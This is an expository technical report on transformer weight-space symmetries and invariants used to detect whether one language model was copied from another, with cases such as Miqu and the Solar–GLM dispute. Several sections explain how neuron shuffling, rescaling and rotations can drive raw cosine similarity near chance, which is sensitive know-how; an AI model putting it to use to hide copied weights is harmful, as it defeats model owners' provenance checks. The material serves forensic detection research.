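# Weight-space symmetries and invariant functions for comparing transformer parameters

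## Transformer weights and the question of common origin

A trained transformer language model consists of numbers called weights. A small current model has about eight billion of them, arranged in a few hundred matrices. The program that runs them differs little between models, so almost everything that distinguishes a model, and almost everything its developer paid for, is in the weights. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can train it a little further, rename it and publish it as new work.

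Comparing two models' weights entry by entry can reveal whether one was derived from the other if nobody has disguised them, but it fails in general because very different weights can compute exactly the same function. A *weight-space symmetry* is a family of changes to the weights, such as all reorderings of a layer's neurons, that can be composed and undone and that leave the output the same for every input. An *invariant* is a quantity computed from the weights that keeps its value under every such change, so it can be used to compare models even after this kind of disguise.

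*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats whether one model is derived from another as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the two models were trained from independent random initializations, the random numbers that fill the matrices before training starts. The null is false for a model and its fine-tuned copy (one trained further on new data), for a model and another cut down from parts of it, and for two models fine-tuned separately from one ancestor. Models with different random seeds count as independent even if they were trained on the same data, or if one was distilled from the other, meaning trained to imitate its outputs. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of copying, because a company could train its model on a rival's answers and the two models would still count as independent. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and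 Khoury, 2026) also distinguishes ancestry of weights from similarity of behaviour, and distilled models counted as unrelated in its benchmarks.

### Who asks, and with what access

The people who want to know whether two models share an origin are mostly model owners. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two situations. In one, a private model leaks. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named Miqu to Hugging Face, the main public repository for weights, and the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that an employee of a business partner had leaked an internal early-access model. Zhu and colleagues' tests on the weights confirmed that Miqu derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. In the other situation, someone breaks a model's licence. Also in 2024, the team behind Llama3-V released a model derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V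 2.5 without attribution, and withdrew it after public scrutiny.

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed an "extraordinary correlation" between a Huawei model, Pangu Pro MoE, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), Huawei's laboratory said it had developed the model independently. South Korea's science ministry runs a programme for domestic foundation models, and KoreaTechDesk reported in January 2026 that an entry counts as built "from scratch" only if its weights were initialized randomly and its training record is complete. One entrant, the start-up Upstage, had just been publicly accused of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

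Published records settle little of this. Hugging Face has a field for a model's parent, but it is optional and nobody verifies it; Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, put the share of models that document no parentage at over 60%. Occasionally nobody needs the weights at all. Users of the coding tool Cursor spotted references to Kimi, a model by Moonshot AI, and the company then confirmed that its Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) recounts. (Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorized commercial partnership, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.)

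*Who Built This Model?* (2026) classifies methods for tracing a model's origin by the access they need. Black-box methods query the model, while white-box methods examine its internals. Comparing invariants is a static white-box method, meaning that it analyses the weights directly. It requires access to both sets of weights, which is possible when the models are openly published or when an owner has obtained the suspect model's files, but not when the suspect model is available only through a web interface.

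### A Llama-type model, with shapes

Most of the disputed models share the basic design of Meta's Llama series. *Survey and Evaluation of Converging Architecture in LLMs* (2024) found Google's Gemma mostly consistent with it, apart from the activation function and, in the smaller model, the sharing of attention heads. Researchers still train models of this type, and *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three sizes. The worked example below is Llama-3.1-8B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its main dimensions, and *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) reprints the finer settings.

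Tokens (the word pieces a model works on) are row vectors throughout this report, and weights multiply them from the right, so a token $x$ with $d$ coordinates becomes $xW$, where $W$ has $d$ rows. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same convention. Zhu and colleagues use column vectors, and transposing every matrix converts between the two.

The *embedding matrix* $E$ has one row per vocabulary entry. Looking up the rows for $n$ input tokens gives an $n \times d$ matrix $X$. This matrix is the *residual stream*, with one vector per token that every layer reads from and adds to. In the example, $d$ is 4,096 and there are 32 successive layers.

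Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block starts by normalizing its input. The method is root mean square normalization, or RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for the older LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,\mathrm{diag}(g), \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}.$$

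The vector $g$ is the *gain*, a learned multiplier for each coordinate, and $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ is the matrix with $g$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For $x = (3, 4)$ and $g = (1, 0.5)$, the root mean square is $\sqrt{12.5} \approx 3.54$. Dividing $x$ by it gives $(0.85, 1.13)$, and multiplying by the gain gives $(0.85, 0.57)$. Doubling $x$ would not change the result, because the division cancels the factor. In software the cancellation is only approximate, because a tiny constant, here $10^{-5}$, is added under the root to avoid dividing by zero. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm does neither, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) explains, and the missing subtraction matters a good deal when the residual stream is rotated.

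Attention moves information between tokens. Write $\hat X$ for the normalized stream and $\hat x_s$ for its row at position $s$. The block has 32 query heads, each working in $k = 128$ coordinates. Head $i$ owns 128 columns of the query matrix $W_Q$, which form a $4{,}096 \times 128$ matrix $W_Q^{(i)}$. Keys and values work the same way, except that there are only 8 heads of each, so $W_K$ and $W_V$ have 1,024 columns, and four query heads share each key-value head. This is *grouped-query attention*. Meta adopted it to speed up the model and to shrink the memory that holds past keys and values. Older models such as Llama-2-13B have one key-value head per query head, as *Weight Patching* (2026) notes. Let $c(i)$ be the key-value head that query head $i$ uses. The score between positions $s$ and $t$ is then

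$$a^{(i)}_{st} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\,\bigl(\hat x_s W_Q^{(i)} R_s\bigr)\bigl(\hat x_t W_K^{(c(i))} R_t\bigr)^{\top}.$$

The matrices $R_s$ and $R_t$ are the *rotary encoding*, or RoPE, and contain no learned weights. $R_s$ splits the 128 coordinates into 64 fixed pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position $s$, at a rate that varies between pairs. Multiplying out the formula leaves $R_s R_t^{\top} = R_{s-t}$ in the middle, so the encoding affects the score only through the offset $s-t$ between the tokens. Because this rotation sits between the query and key matrices, it restricts which transformations can pass from one to the other.

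The softmax function converts each row of scores into non-negative numbers that sum to one, with future positions masked out. Call the resulting $n \times n$ matrix $A_i$. The block uses it to average the value vectors, sends the result through the *attention output matrix* $W_O$, of which head $i$ owns 128 rows, and adds everything to the stream:

$$X \leftarrow X + \sum_{i=1}^{32} A_i\,\hat X\, W_V^{(c(i))}\, W_O^{(i)}.$$

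The feed-forward block treats every token separately. After a fresh normalization, with a gain of its own, it computes

$$X \leftarrow X + \bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(\hat X W_{\text{gate}}) \odot \hat X W_{\text{up}}\bigr)\, W_{\text{down}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ acts on each number by itself. A *neuron* here is one of the 14,336 hidden coordinates. It consists of a column of $W_{\text{gate}}$, the same column of $W_{\text{up}}$ and the matching row of $W_{\text{down}}$. The equations in *HuRef* have a simpler block without a gate, so results about it need adapting before they apply to Llama.

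After the last layer, the model applies one more RMSNorm and then the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which turns each token's vector into a score for every vocabulary entry. A final softmax converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, while the smaller Llama-3.2 models use one matrix for both. The model has no bias terms.

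| Weights | Shape | In Llama-3.1-8B | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding $E$ | vocabulary × width | 128,256 × 4,096 | 1 |
| Query $W_Q$ | width × (query heads · $k$) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 32 |
| Key $W_K$, value $W_V$ | width × (key-value heads · $k$) | 4,096 × 1,024 | 32 each |
| Attention output $W_O$ | (query heads · $k$) × width | 4,096 × 4,096 | 32 |
| $W_{\text{gate}}$, $W_{\text{up}}$ | width × neurons | 4,096 × 14,336 | 32 each |
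| $W_{\text{down}}$ | neurons × width | 14,336 × 4,096 | 32 |
| Gain $g$ | width | 4,096 | 65 |
| Unembedding $W_U$ | width × vocabulary | 4,096 × 128,256 | 1 |

These shapes add up to 8,030,261,248 weights. The feed-forward block contains about four fifths of each layer's weights. The gains make up roughly 0.003% of the model, so an accusation based on them alone relies on a very small part of it.

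### Four kinds of matrix

Function-preserving transformations of a transformer mostly come down to multiplying weights by a matrix in one place and undoing it in another. Four kinds of matrix do this work. Here is a 2 by 2 example of each:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

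A *permutation matrix* has a single 1 in every row and every column, and zeros elsewhere. It reorders coordinates, as in $(x_1, x_2)P = (x_2, x_1)$. A *signed permutation matrix* may have $-1$ in place of any of the 1s, so it can also flip signs, as in $(x_1, x_2)S = (x_2, -x_1)$.

An *orthogonal matrix* is a square matrix whose transpose is its inverse, $QQ^{\top} = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by it preserves lengths and angles. The example is a rotation by about 53 degrees, so it sends $(1, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$, which still has length 1. Reflections are orthogonal too. An *invertible matrix* only needs an inverse, so it may stretch and shear. $C$ sends $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, and its inverse, with rows $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$, sends $(2, 1)$ back to $(1, 0)$.

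Every permutation matrix is a signed permutation matrix, every signed permutation matrix is orthogonal, and every orthogonal matrix is invertible. Each of these sets is much larger than the one before it. For $n$ coordinates there are $n!$ permutation matrices and $2^n\,n!$ signed ones, both finite numbers. Orthogonal matrices form a continuum with $n(n-1)/2$ free parameters, and invertible matrices have $n^2$. For a single head of width 128, these counts are 8,128 and 16,384.

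### Cosine similarity and singular values

The *cosine similarity* of two vectors of equal length is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert},$$

where $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\lVert a \rVert = \sqrt{a \cdot a}$. It is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and $-1$ for opposite ones. *Raw cosine similarity* applies this to whole models, with all the weights of each written as one long vector. Zeng and colleagues measured it against Meta's original LLaMA-7B. Ten models that others had trained further from it scored between 0.995 and 0.999. Four independently trained models of the same size scored between 0.003 and 0.015.

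A high cosine is meaningful only relative to a baseline, and this was the central issue in the Korean dispute. Digital Today reported that the dispute began with a GitHub post on 1 January 2026 by the head of Sionic AI, another start-up. The accusation against Upstage was based on a cosine of 96.8% between the two models' normalization weights, or gains. But gains start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so any two gain vectors point in roughly the same direction. For example, $(0.9, 1.0)$ and $(1.0, 0.9)$ have a cosine of 0.994, but subtracting each vector's mean changes it to $-1$.

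Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* carried out that subtraction on the models' gains and revised the company's own claim. The cosine similarity between Solar and GLM dropped to about 0.01. Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, had a raw cosine of 0.99 with each of them, which dropped to 0.02, while INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned GLM, stayed near 1.0. Values as small as 0.01 and 0.02 are expected by chance, since two independent random vectors with 4,096 centred entries typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ in magnitude. The gains therefore gave no evidence of copying, but they are too small a part of the model to prove independence.

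Cosine similarity needs coordinates that match up between the two models. Singular values are less demanding. Any matrix $A$ factors as

$$A = L\,\Sigma\,M^{\top},$$

with $L$ and $M$ orthogonal and $\Sigma$ zero except for non-negative numbers on its diagonal, in decreasing order. Those numbers are the *singular values* of $A$, and $A$ determines them uniquely. They are the factors by which $A$ stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and their squares are the eigenvalues of $A^{\top}A$ (up to extra zeros when $A$ is not square). The matrix $C$ above has singular values of about 2.29 and 0.87. An orthogonal matrix stretches nothing, so all of its singular values are 1.

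Multiplying a matrix on either side by orthogonal matrices leaves its singular values unchanged, and much of the comparison of disguised models relies on this standard theorem. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are orthogonal, then $Q_1 A Q_2 = (Q_1 L)\,\Sigma\,(M^{\top} Q_2)$, which is again a factorization of the required form with the same $\Sigma$. Multiplying by other invertible matrices can change the singular values. For example, multiplying the identity by $C$ changes its singular values from 1 and 1 to 2.29 and 0.87.

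## When different weights compute the same function

Raw cosine similarity is the obvious test of common origin, and it works very well on undisguised models. It needs only the two weight files, with no prompts or training data. Zeng and colleagues compared several models with LLaMA-7B and found that even heavily retrained descendants scored high. Chinese-LLaMA, whose developers continued pretraining in a new language, scored 0.9968, and MiniGPT-4, which can also process images, scored 0.9970. Sharing a recipe or a developer with LLaMA-7B was not enough to produce a high score. OpenLLaMA, a project to reproduce LLaMA from scratch, scored 0.0116, and Meta's own LLaMA-2 scored 0.0151.

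The same researchers tested whether someone who copied a model could remove the similarity by further training. They repeated the fine-tuning that turns LLaMA-7B into Alpaca, an instruction-following model, but penalized the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the new and original weights in the training loss. Ordinary Alpaca averaged 62.5% on eight benchmarks. With the penalty, the average was 40.3% at a similarity of 0.971 and 33.4% at 0.872, and it stayed near 33% down to 0.776. Random guessing would average about 34%, because three of the benchmarks offer two answers and five offer four.

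The experiment by Zeng and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that a model can hardly keep its abilities without staying highly similar to its base. A gradient step on this penalty subtracts a multiple of the original weights (and adjusts the overall length), so it erases what the model has learned. The penalty doesn't steer training towards other weights that compute the same function, although such weights exist. Zeng and colleagues themselves note that shuffling the hidden neurons can sharply reduce the cosine similarity without affecting performance.

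A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to check this. The first neuron has incoming weights $(3, 0)$ and outgoing weight 1. The second has incoming weights $(0, 1)$ and outgoing weight 2. For any activation function $\sigma$, the network computes

$$f(x) = 1\cdot\sigma(3x_1) + 2\cdot\sigma(x_2).$$

With the incoming weights listed first, the weight vector is $(3, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2)$. Swapping the neurons turns it into $(0, 1, 3, 0, 2, 1)$. The function stays the same because the swap only reverses the order of two terms in a sum. Both vectors have squared length 15 and their dot product is 4, so their cosine similarity is $4/15 \approx 0.27$, much lower than for any of the ruined models above.

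### Symmetries and orbits

Fix an architecture, and write $\theta$ for the list of all its weights and $f_\theta(x)$ for its output on input $x$. A *function-preserving transformation* replaces $\theta$ with some $\theta'$ such that $f_{\theta'}(x) = f_\theta(x)$ for every $x$. A weight-space symmetry, as a family $G$ of such transformations that one can compose and undo, is what mathematicians call a group. Its members must work whatever weights they start from. In the notation of Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of the field, the condition is

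$$f_{g\cdot\theta}(x) = f_\theta(x) \quad \text{for all } g \in G, \text{ all } \theta \text{ and all } x.$$

The survey also defines weaker symmetries, which preserve the output only on a particular batch of data or preserve only the average loss. Using one of these to disguise a model would change how it behaves on other inputs.

The *orbit* of a model is the set of all weight settings that its symmetries can reach, $\{g\cdot\theta : g \in G\}$. Under reordering, the two-neuron network's orbit has two points. If two orbits share a point, they are the same orbit, because a symmetry can take either model to the shared point and another can take it from there to the other model. Every weight setting therefore belongs to exactly one orbit, and all models on the same orbit compute the same function.

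The definition of "same function" must also specify the output. Adding the same vector to every column of the unembedding matrix changes every vocabulary entry's score by the same amount, and the final softmax cancels this change, so the next-token probabilities stay the same. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) lists this shift among the symmetries of deep networks, but it is a symmetry only if the output is the probabilities rather than the scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, the added vector has 4,096 free entries. The shift is generally not a symmetry in a model that uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, because it would also change the input embeddings.

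### The feed-forward block

The feed-forward block of a Llama-type model is a sum over neurons. Let $g_j$ and $u_j$ be column $j$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and let $d_j$ be row $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. For a normalized token $x$, the block adds to the residual stream

$$\sum_{j=1}^{14{,}336} \mathrm{SiLU}(x g_j)\,(x u_j)\, d_j.$$

Both $x g_j$ and $x u_j$ are single numbers, so each neuron contributes a multiple of its row $d_j$. The block symmetries discussed below all follow from this formula by short calculations.

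Reordering the neurons reorders the terms of the sum. In matrix form, for any permutation matrix $P$,

$$W_{\text{gate}} \to W_{\text{gate}}P, \qquad W_{\text{up}} \to W_{\text{up}}P, \qquad W_{\text{down}} \to P^{\top}W_{\text{down}}.$$

All three matrices must use the same $P$, or one neuron's gate would multiply another's value. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) states this as a proposition and extends it to any activation that acts on each coordinate separately. The hidden coordinates cannot be rotated freely, because rotating a vector and then applying SiLU to each coordinate generally gives a different result from applying SiLU first and then rotating.

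The gate also makes a second symmetry possible. The number $x u_j$ enters the formula only as a factor, so multiplying $u_j$ by any nonzero $c_j$ and dividing $d_j$ by it leaves the neuron's contribution alone. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes this for all neurons at once as

$$W_{\text{up}} \to W_{\text{up}}S, \qquad W_{\text{down}} \to S^{-1}W_{\text{down}},$$

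where $S$ is any diagonal matrix without zeros on the diagonal. The gate matrix does not change. Setting some $c_j$ to $-1$ flips the signs of those neurons' up columns and down rows, so sign flips are a special case of the scaling, as *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) notes.

Scaling the gate itself does not work, because no single number can undo the scaling on every input. If the gate is doubled, the SiLU output must be divided by $\mathrm{SiLU}(2)/\mathrm{SiLU}(1) \approx 2.41$ for a token with $x g_j = 1$, but by $\mathrm{SiLU}(-2)/\mathrm{SiLU}(-1) \approx 0.89$ for a token with $x g_j = -1$. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every positive $c$, so a block with a ReLU gate would allow positive scaling of the gate as well.

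In a plain block without a gate, every neuron's value goes through the activation, so the activation determines whether flipping signs or scaling can leave the function unchanged. Flipping signs requires $\sigma(-z) = -\sigma(z)$, which holds for tanh but not for ReLU. With GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU, neither flipping nor scaling works in general. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore allows only permutation for a GELU layer, but a broader family of symmetries for a ReLU layer.

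| Feed-forward block | Reorder neurons | Rescale a neuron | Flip a neuron's signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, tanh | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plain, ReLU | Yes | By positive factors | No |
| Plain, GELU or SiLU | Yes | No | No |
| Gated, SiLU (Llama type) | Yes | Up and down weights, any nonzero factor | Up and down weights |

One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has $14{,}336!$ possible reorderings, a number with more than 53,000 digits. Each of the 32 layers can use its own reordering, so the total has about 1.7 million digits. Sign flips multiply the count for each layer by $2^{14{,}336}$, and the scale factors add 14,336 continuous parameters per layer.

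The three operations affect raw cosine similarity differently. These rough estimates assume that the three matrices of a block have equal norms and that different neurons have unrelated weights. A random reordering brings the block's cosine with its original close to zero. Flipping the signs of half the neurons brings it to about one third, because the contributions of the up and down matrices cancel while the gate matrix is unchanged. Scaling a single neuron by a huge $c_j$ brings it to about $1/\sqrt{3 \times 14{,}336} \approx 0.005$ if all columns and rows are equally long, because the whole block then points almost exactly along that neuron's up column. The change is obvious from the column norms, but the cosine alone looks like that of an unrelated model.

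### Renumbering experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with several parallel ones, the *experts*, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The disputed Pangu Pro MoE is of this type. The router has a matrix with one column $r_e$ per expert. It scores expert $e$ as $x r_e$, keeps the set $T(x)$ of highest-scoring experts, and adds up their outputs with weights $p_e(x)$ that a softmax computes from the scores:

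$$\sum_{e \in T(x)} p_e(x)\,\mathrm{FF}_e(x).$$

Reordering the experts, along with the router's columns, leaves the sum unchanged. Eight experts can be ordered in 40,320 ways and 128 experts in about $4 \times 10^{215}$, again separately in each layer. Inside each expert, all the symmetries of an ordinary feed-forward block still hold. But a neuron cannot in general move from one expert to another, because the router weights the two experts differently and often selects only one of them.

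A softmax router has a further symmetry, for the same reason as the unembedding matrix. Adding the same vector to every column of its weight matrix shifts every expert's score by the same amount, which changes neither the selection of experts nor their mixing weights.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) proves two theorems about the converse, showing what follows if two mixture layers compute the same function. One is for routers that use every expert, and the other is for routers that keep only the top few. The top-few case is harder because the output can jump where the selection changes. Both theorems treat each expert as a black box, so they don't cover symmetries among the neurons within an expert.

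### Rounding and approximate copies

The identities above hold for real numbers, but most published models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, therefore separates three claims about a transformed model after it is saved. The strictest is that the output error on sampled inputs is exactly zero. A weaker one is that the error stays below a stated threshold. The weakest is that the model behaves almost the same on real text, with the difference measured.

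Whether a scaling meets the strictest standard depends on the factor. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so the up-down scaling is exact if every $c_j$ is a power of two and no number becomes too large or too small to store. A factor of 3 generally causes rounding. Reordering neurons doesn't change any stored number, but the hardware may then add their contributions in a different order, which can slightly change a floating-point sum.

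Koike-Akino searched for equivalent versions of a model that compress better. For SmolLM2-135M, whose compressed file is about 208.5 million bytes, a search over exact transformations saved 14,416 bytes. A search that also accepted small changes in the model's predictions saved about 43 million bytes, or 20.8%. Compressed size only indirectly measures how much each search could change the weights, but the gap suggests that near equivalence allows far more change than exact equivalence. Someone hiding a copied model does not need exact equivalence either, since customers would not notice tiny numerical differences in its outputs.

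However, approximate equivalence is not transitive, unlike equivalence under symmetry. If model A is within some tolerance of B, and B is within the same tolerance of C, then A and C may still differ by more than that tolerance. Approximately equal models therefore do not form separate classes the way orbits do, and no theorem guarantees that an invariant stays fixed among them. At best the invariant changes little, and the size of the change has to be measured.

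### Symmetry and further training

Fine-tuning also changes a model's weights, but it is meant to change the output, and it usually moves the weights only a short distance. This gradual change is called *drift*. A symmetry can move the weights a long way without changing the output. Someone who copies a model can fine-tune it and apply a symmetry, so a useful comparison has to be exactly invariant to symmetries and reasonably tolerant of drift.

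The order in which the copier does them turns out to matter. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) works out what the up-down scaling does to the gradients that drive training. If $u_j$ becomes $c_j u_j$ and $d_j$ becomes $d_j / c_j$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{u_j} \to \frac{1}{c_j}\nabla_{u_j}, \qquad \nabla_{d_j} \to c_j\,\nabla_{d_j}.$$

With $c_j = 10$, the up column is ten times larger and its gradient ten times smaller. In one step of plain gradient descent, the column's relative change is therefore 100 times smaller than in the original, while the down row's is 100 times larger. The copy and the original generally no longer compute the same function after this step.

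In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) rescaled matrix pairs in both the attention and the feed-forward blocks of a partly trained model with 123.8 million weights, using factors that grew with depth. The rescaling changed the loss on held-out text by less than 0.000074. After 5,000 more training steps, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) averaged 24.62 for the rescaled copy and 20.84 for the unmodified model over seven runs.

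Reordering doesn't have this drawback. Adam, a common optimizer, treats each weight separately, so if the original and a reordered copy are trained on the same data in the same sequence, they will still differ only in the order of their weights, apart from rounding. A copier who wants to use scaling can also avoid the drawback by fine-tuning first and rescaling just before publication.

### Llama-2-7B compared with itself

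Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, measured how much these disguises affect raw cosine similarity in a full-size model, Llama-2-7B. Raw similarity was one of the baselines for GhostSpec, the comparison method they were developing. In one disguised copy, they randomly shuffled the feed-forward neurons. In another, they left the feed-forward blocks unchanged and applied random rotations and scalings to the attention matrices, which have their own symmetries.

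| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Change | Same function? | Raw cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Fine-tuning | No | 0.9986 |
| Rescaled copy | Attention matrices rotated and scaled | Yes | 0.5970 |
| Llemma-7B | Further training, ending with mathematics | No | 0.5052 |
| Permuted copy | Feed-forward neurons shuffled | Yes | 0.3863 |

By raw cosine similarity, a fine-tuned chat model is closer to Llama-2-7B than a shuffled copy of Llama-2-7B is. Llemma shows a different problem with this measure. It is a working model that nobody disguised, yet ordinary training reduced its similarity to Llama-2-7B to about 0.51. This is further evidence against treating the result of the penalty experiment as a general law.

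The cosine for the permuted copy is about what one would expect. Feed-forward matrices hold 64% of the weights of Llama-2-7B. If weights are about equally large throughout the model and the shuffled feed-forward matrices contribute nothing to the cosine, the remaining 36% should give a value of about 0.36. Attention matrices hold 32% of the weights, so the same reasoning gives 0.68 for the rescaled copy. The measured value is lower, perhaps because the scaling increased the norm of the attention matrices and so gave them more influence on the cosine.

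Both copies would still have been detected in this study. For each method, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated related from unrelated pairs in their collection of 55. The threshold for raw similarity was 0.12, and both copies score well above it. But each disguise changed only one part of the model, and a copier could use both. Then only the embedding and unembedding matrices and the gains, about 4% of the weights, would still match, and the same estimate gives a cosine of about 0.04, below the threshold. Rotating the residual stream would change those weights too.

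### Whether the list of symmetries is complete

Designers build an invariant to stay the same under the symmetries they know about. If other symmetries exist, someone who copied a model could use one to change the invariant without changing the model's output, and the comparison would miss the copy. Researchers therefore want to know whether the known symmetries can always turn one network into any other that computes the same function.

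Zhao and colleagues trace the question of when different weights compute the same function to Robert Hecht-Nielsen. In 1990 he described the reordering of neurons and constructed a cone in weight space that contains a reordered copy of every possible network, so a search for good weights could ignore the rest of the space. For a network with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons, the cone takes up only $1/h$ of the space. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same number of neurons and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips. Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel published a related result in 1993.

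The conditions exclude networks with redundant parts. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can be anything. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so that sum can be split between them in any way. Both changes preserve the function without being reorderings or sign flips, but only when the weights have these special values. They are therefore transformations of particular models, not symmetries of the architecture.

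In a ReLU network, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax + b)$ outputs zero for every $x$ when $(a, b) = (0, 0)$ and when $(a, b) = (0, -1)$, but no rescaling turns one pair into the other. Researchers call such cases hidden symmetries. According to the survey, Grigsby and colleagues proved in 2023 that if every layer is wider than the input, a positive-measure set of weights has no hidden symmetries. In their experiments, the chance of having no hidden symmetries increased with width and decreased with depth.

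These theorems concern plain networks without gates, attention or normalization, so none of them covers the Llama block. Even in plain networks, SiLU does not satisfy the usual assumptions about the activation. For example, a 1993 theorem by Albertini and Sontag requires the second derivative to be zero at the origin, but for SiLU it is one half. Another, by Kůrková and Kainen, requires the activation to level off at both ends, but SiLU grows without limit.

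Gated blocks also have redundancies of their own. SiLU satisfies $\mathrm{SiLU}(-z) = \mathrm{SiLU}(z) - z$, so reversing the sign of a neuron's gate column changes its contribution by $-(x g)(x u)\,d$. If the block contains a second neuron with the gate and up columns exchanged and the down row negated, reversing its gate changes the output by $+(x u)(x g)\,d$. The two changes cancel, so reversing both gates together preserves the function. There is no obvious reason for training to produce such pairs, but a uniqueness theorem for gated blocks would have to exclude them explicitly.

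Zeng and colleagues state that their list covers every rearrangement that preserves both the architecture and the output, but they give no uniqueness proof. The list is incomplete for the LLaMA models in their experiments because it includes neuron reordering but omits the up-down scaling and the sign flips that a gate makes possible.

Even a complete list of symmetries would fully cover only copies that nobody has trained further. Uniqueness theorems assume that two networks have exactly equal outputs, usually on all inputs, and a fine-tuned copy does not meet that condition. Its weights lie near the original's orbit but not on it, at a distance that depends on how much further training it has had.

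## Transformations inside the attention layer

The activation in the feed-forward block rules out rotating the hidden coordinates, but an attention head has no activation between its value and output matrices. Without rotary encoding, there is also nothing between its query and key matrices. Each pair affects the output only through its product, so changing both matrices leaves the output the same as long as the changes cancel.

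### Heads, values and outputs

It is simplest to begin with a model that has one key-value head per query head. Renumbering its heads with a permutation $\pi$ only reorders the terms of the sum that the attention block adds to the residual stream:

$$\sum_i A_{\pi(i)}\hat X W_V^{(\pi(i))} W_O^{(\pi(i))} = \sum_i A_i \hat X W_V^{(i)} W_O^{(i)}.$$

When attention heads are reordered, each head's query, key and value columns and its output rows must move together to keep the layer's output unchanged. A layer with 32 heads has $32! \approx 2.6 \times 10^{35}$ possible head orders.

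Inside a single head, any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $N$ cancels between value and output:

$$(W_V N)(N^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O.$$

The attention weights $A_i$ don't affect this symmetry, because they multiply from the left and mix tokens, while $N$ multiplies from the right and mixes coordinates. Rotary encoding changes only $A_i$, so the symmetry holds with or without it. For a head of width 128, $N$ has $128^2 = 16{,}384$ free parameters.

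Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, used rotations of this kind to find a version of a model that degrades less when its numbers are rounded to four bits. The method also rotates the feed-forward activations, which adds a multiplication while the model runs. Bento and Seabra fine-tuned models with and without the rotations. At 16-bit precision, perplexity on one passage of 2,048 tokens was the same either way, at 9.56 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 4.08 for Llama-2-7B. With weights rounded to four bits, Qwen's perplexity was 27.69 without the rotations and 16.76 with them, so two copies that compute the same function can stop being equivalent when compressed.

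### Queries and keys without rotary encoding

The original transformer marked positions by adding a fixed vector to each token. That changes the input to attention but not its formula, so it has no effect on the symmetries, as Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, point out. The score between two tokens then depends on the weights only through $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, and any invertible $M$ cancels:

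$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^{\top} = W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top},$$

where $M^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. This gives another 16,384 free numbers per head.

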